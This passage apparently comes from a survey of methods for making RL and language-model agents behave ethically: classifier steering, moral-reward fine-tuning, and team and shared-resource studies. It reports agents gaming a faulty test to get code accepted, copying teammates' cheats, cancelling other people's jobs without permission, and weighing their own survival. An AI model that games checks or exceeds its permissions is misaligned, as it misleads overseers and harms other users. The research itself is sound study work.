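Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained agent alone and change its choices during play. For each action, a classifier estimates how likely it is to involve a particular harm, such as killing. The program turns these estimates into a set of probabilities that favours the least harmful actions, then mixes it with the agent's own probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_ethics(a)

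The mixing parameter α runs from 0, where the agent follows its learned policy, to 1, where the classifier alone sets the action probabilities. Suppose an agent would steal with probability 0.8 and the classifier gives stealing a probability of 0.1. The agent then steals with probability 0.45 at α = 0.5, 0.24 at α = 0.8 and 0.1 at α = 1. Raising α only makes theft rarer, because the classifier never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, whereas an ethical weight above the threshold would make an optimal agent stop stealing altogether.

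Steering lowered the agent's score considerably. At α = 0.5, the agent lost 14.1 points and its violations fell by 62 units, a loss of 0.23 points per unit. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowered the score by another 3.7 points and violations by another 5.4 units, or 0.69 points per unit. The artificial conscience lowered the score by only 0.04 points per unit. The steered agent at α = 0.5 committed slightly fewer violations than the agent with a conscience, but scored 12 points less.

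This comparison slightly understates how well steering works, because each steered agent avoided only one kind of harm and the totals average over all of them. On deception, steering at α = 0.5 did clearly better than the conscience, with 79 against 98. On killing, the two were level, and steering did better only at higher α.

Much of the loss probably comes from the formula itself. Suppose neither of two actions is harmful, and the agent picks the better one for its task with probability 0.9. The classifier therefore gives each action 0.5. At α = 0.5, the probability of picking the better action falls to 0.7, so the agent plays worse even though the choice has no ethical stakes. Lexicographic Q-learning, covered in an earlier section, avoids this by removing the harmful actions and choosing among the rest by task performance.

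Avoiding one harm can also increase another. The games often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence, and Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions. They also ran the method in reverse on agents trained with a conscience and raised deception and killing almost to the levels of agents trained only for points. Anyone who runs an agent can therefore undo its ethical training, which matters in an environment open to other people's agents.

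Steering avoids retraining, which takes several hours per game. But the steered agents were Q-learners that read text, each trained on a single game, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a general-purpose language model. Such a model often writes its next action freely, so a classifier would first need a list of candidate actions to compare.

### Fine-tuning with moral rewards

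Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, is the closest equivalent to learning in an ethical environment. Tennant and colleagues gave moral rewards to simple learners in matrix games and later to language models. The language model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in text and was trained with a reward that depended on its own actions or on the consequences for both players. They also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other matrix games.

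*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, tests whether training transfers to settings that differ more from the training game than other matrix games do. It trains models on games described only in numbers, with no moral language, then puts them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer, and the complexity of the training environment had to suit the model's ability. A designer therefore can't assume that a model trained to cooperate in one game will behave well elsewhere.

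*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* fine-tunes GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. The researchers wrote two utility functions for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The first describes a purely selfish player, and the second describes a player that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They calculated each player's best moves and trained the model to copy them. This approach keeps the designer's trade-off explicit, as an ethical weight does, but someone has to solve the game before training starts.

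*MoralReason* (2025) trained models to reason according to a chosen moral theory and tested them on unfamiliar written dilemmas. Alignment with utilitarianism rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, and alignment with duty ethics from about 0.21 to 0.66. Virtue ethics was harder to teach. These scores measure answers to dilemmas, and a model that answers well may still act differently when its task gives it a reason to.

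*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests unmodified models in a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game where the most profitable move is unethical, such as breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. The models did not consistently choose the ethical move, and more capable models were not generally better. Their choices depended heavily on which game they were playing and whether their survival was at stake. So models can respond strongly to their circumstances even if, as the GPT-4o researchers found, they respond weakly to the size of a payoff.

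### A rule against cheating

Most deployed agents never train on the environment's rewards, so the designer has to rely on written instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how well agents follow a written rule when the environment rewards breaking it. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, but the system automatically accepted any code that passed.

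The results below all come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, across several experiments.

| What the agent saw besides the rule | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that passing code is accepted, working alone | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
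| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Adding one sentence about acceptance raised cheating from rare to common, so describing the incentive was enough to change behaviour. In the terms of ethical embedding, the task reward favoured cheating, and breaking the written rule carried no penalty. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove the reward for cheating.

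Incentives don't fully explain the cheating. A third of agents cheated even after the reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, although a reward-maximising agent would have little reason to copy something that had just failed. Vaid suggests that the teammate's code also showed the agents how to pass the test, because it was the only code they could see that did. The penalty in the audit note also had a limited effect, perhaps because the agents had only read about it and never incurred it.

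In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The model mattered as much as the environment. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases without any incentive. A designer therefore can't calculate from the environment alone how strong an incentive must be. One developer's models aren't always more honest than another's either, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

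### Making one agent responsible

Agents that behave well alone may not do so in a team. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that aligning a team is an organisational problem that depends on how the agents interact as well as how each was trained.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by asking either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

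In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the gap was at most about 5 points for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Good behaviour by a single agent therefore didn't predict how a team of the same agents would behave.

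Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system, notice that it missed patients or fix the problem. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agents' advantage across all models from 24 points to 4. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the behaviours directly, and the language model that identified them in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

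Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor having coders review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document first and to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. In a separate test on consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

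The agents need a way to tell which of them should act, as in the pond example, where one rescuer is enough. Naming a lead agent provides one. The equal-treatment condition on ethical rewards would still allow a lead if the state recorded which agent had that role.

Srinivasan and colleagues aimed for these teams to reproduce the compromise that a single agent chose, which may not be the right one. A best-ethical policy would give patients strict priority, which would mean treating everybody, at $4,000 each, unless the program could identify every case of sepsis.

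### When agents serve different people

All the agents in the sepsis team worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource, which is closer to the gathering game. It compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that serves everyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

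| Shared resource | Separate agents | Coordinator | What helped separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | A stated order of priority and dropping the last item (97%) |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%) |

In the clinic, Opus 5 often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment. A clear written rule against offering these patients any alternative to a same-day visit was enough for the group to do better than the coordinator.

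Rules worked less well when agents placed group orders and bookings. Each scenario included one person with a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. House rules against overriding others and checking out early helped, but the separate agents still honoured the request much less often than the coordinator, and the overrides continued. Often the agent that placed the order had not yet received the message containing the request, which no rule about respecting requests could fix.

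Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed episodes with various changes. When only a lead agent could place the order, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 47 per cent of reruns, hardly more than the 46 per cent with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73 per cent. The block works like the shields described in an earlier section, because the platform enforces it whatever the agent tries to do.

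The computing task also shows why a group total is a poor measure of ethical behaviour. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. Respecting other people's jobs may therefore have reduced the group's output, and a designer who looked only at output would prefer the agents that interfered.

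The three team studies tested rules, labels, roles and permissions. They provide evidence about these ways of shaping an environment, but they don't directly test ethical embedding because none of them gave agents a numerical ethical reward.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

The embedding guarantees assume that each agent learns a policy that maximises its reward. A deployed language model with fixed parameters doesn't learn this way, and its training may have given it goals that the designer doesn't know. If so, the designer has no task reward R0 from which to calculate the weight.

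The exact calculation also needs a model of the environment with a manageable number of states, and even the five-agent gathering game was too large for it. For a language-model agent, the state includes everything it has read. A text of 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms.

The ethical reward is also harder to calculate. In the apple grid, a program can check whether an agent has ten apples before it takes another. Deciding whether a message is deceptive requires interpreting text, and the classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues used were right about 89 per cent of the time on average. Giving ethics strict priority would make their mistakes more serious.

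The theorems for several agents also require a policy that is best-ethical whatever the other agents do, but in the sepsis team, whether a coder should test the whole system depends on whether a colleague is already doing so.

Even if a best policy exists, other agents can persuade a language model to abandon it, by argument or by example. In one of Vaid's experiments, seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent, although the system accepted the same code in both cases. A weight that made honesty the most rewarding choice would not necessarily prevent this, because the example changed the agents' behaviour without changing the rewards available to them.

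The first assumption holds again if the model is fine-tuned, because it then learns from a reward. A designer could train it on R0 + w·Re and search for a sufficient weight w by trial, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues did in the gathering game, but the result would apply only to that model.
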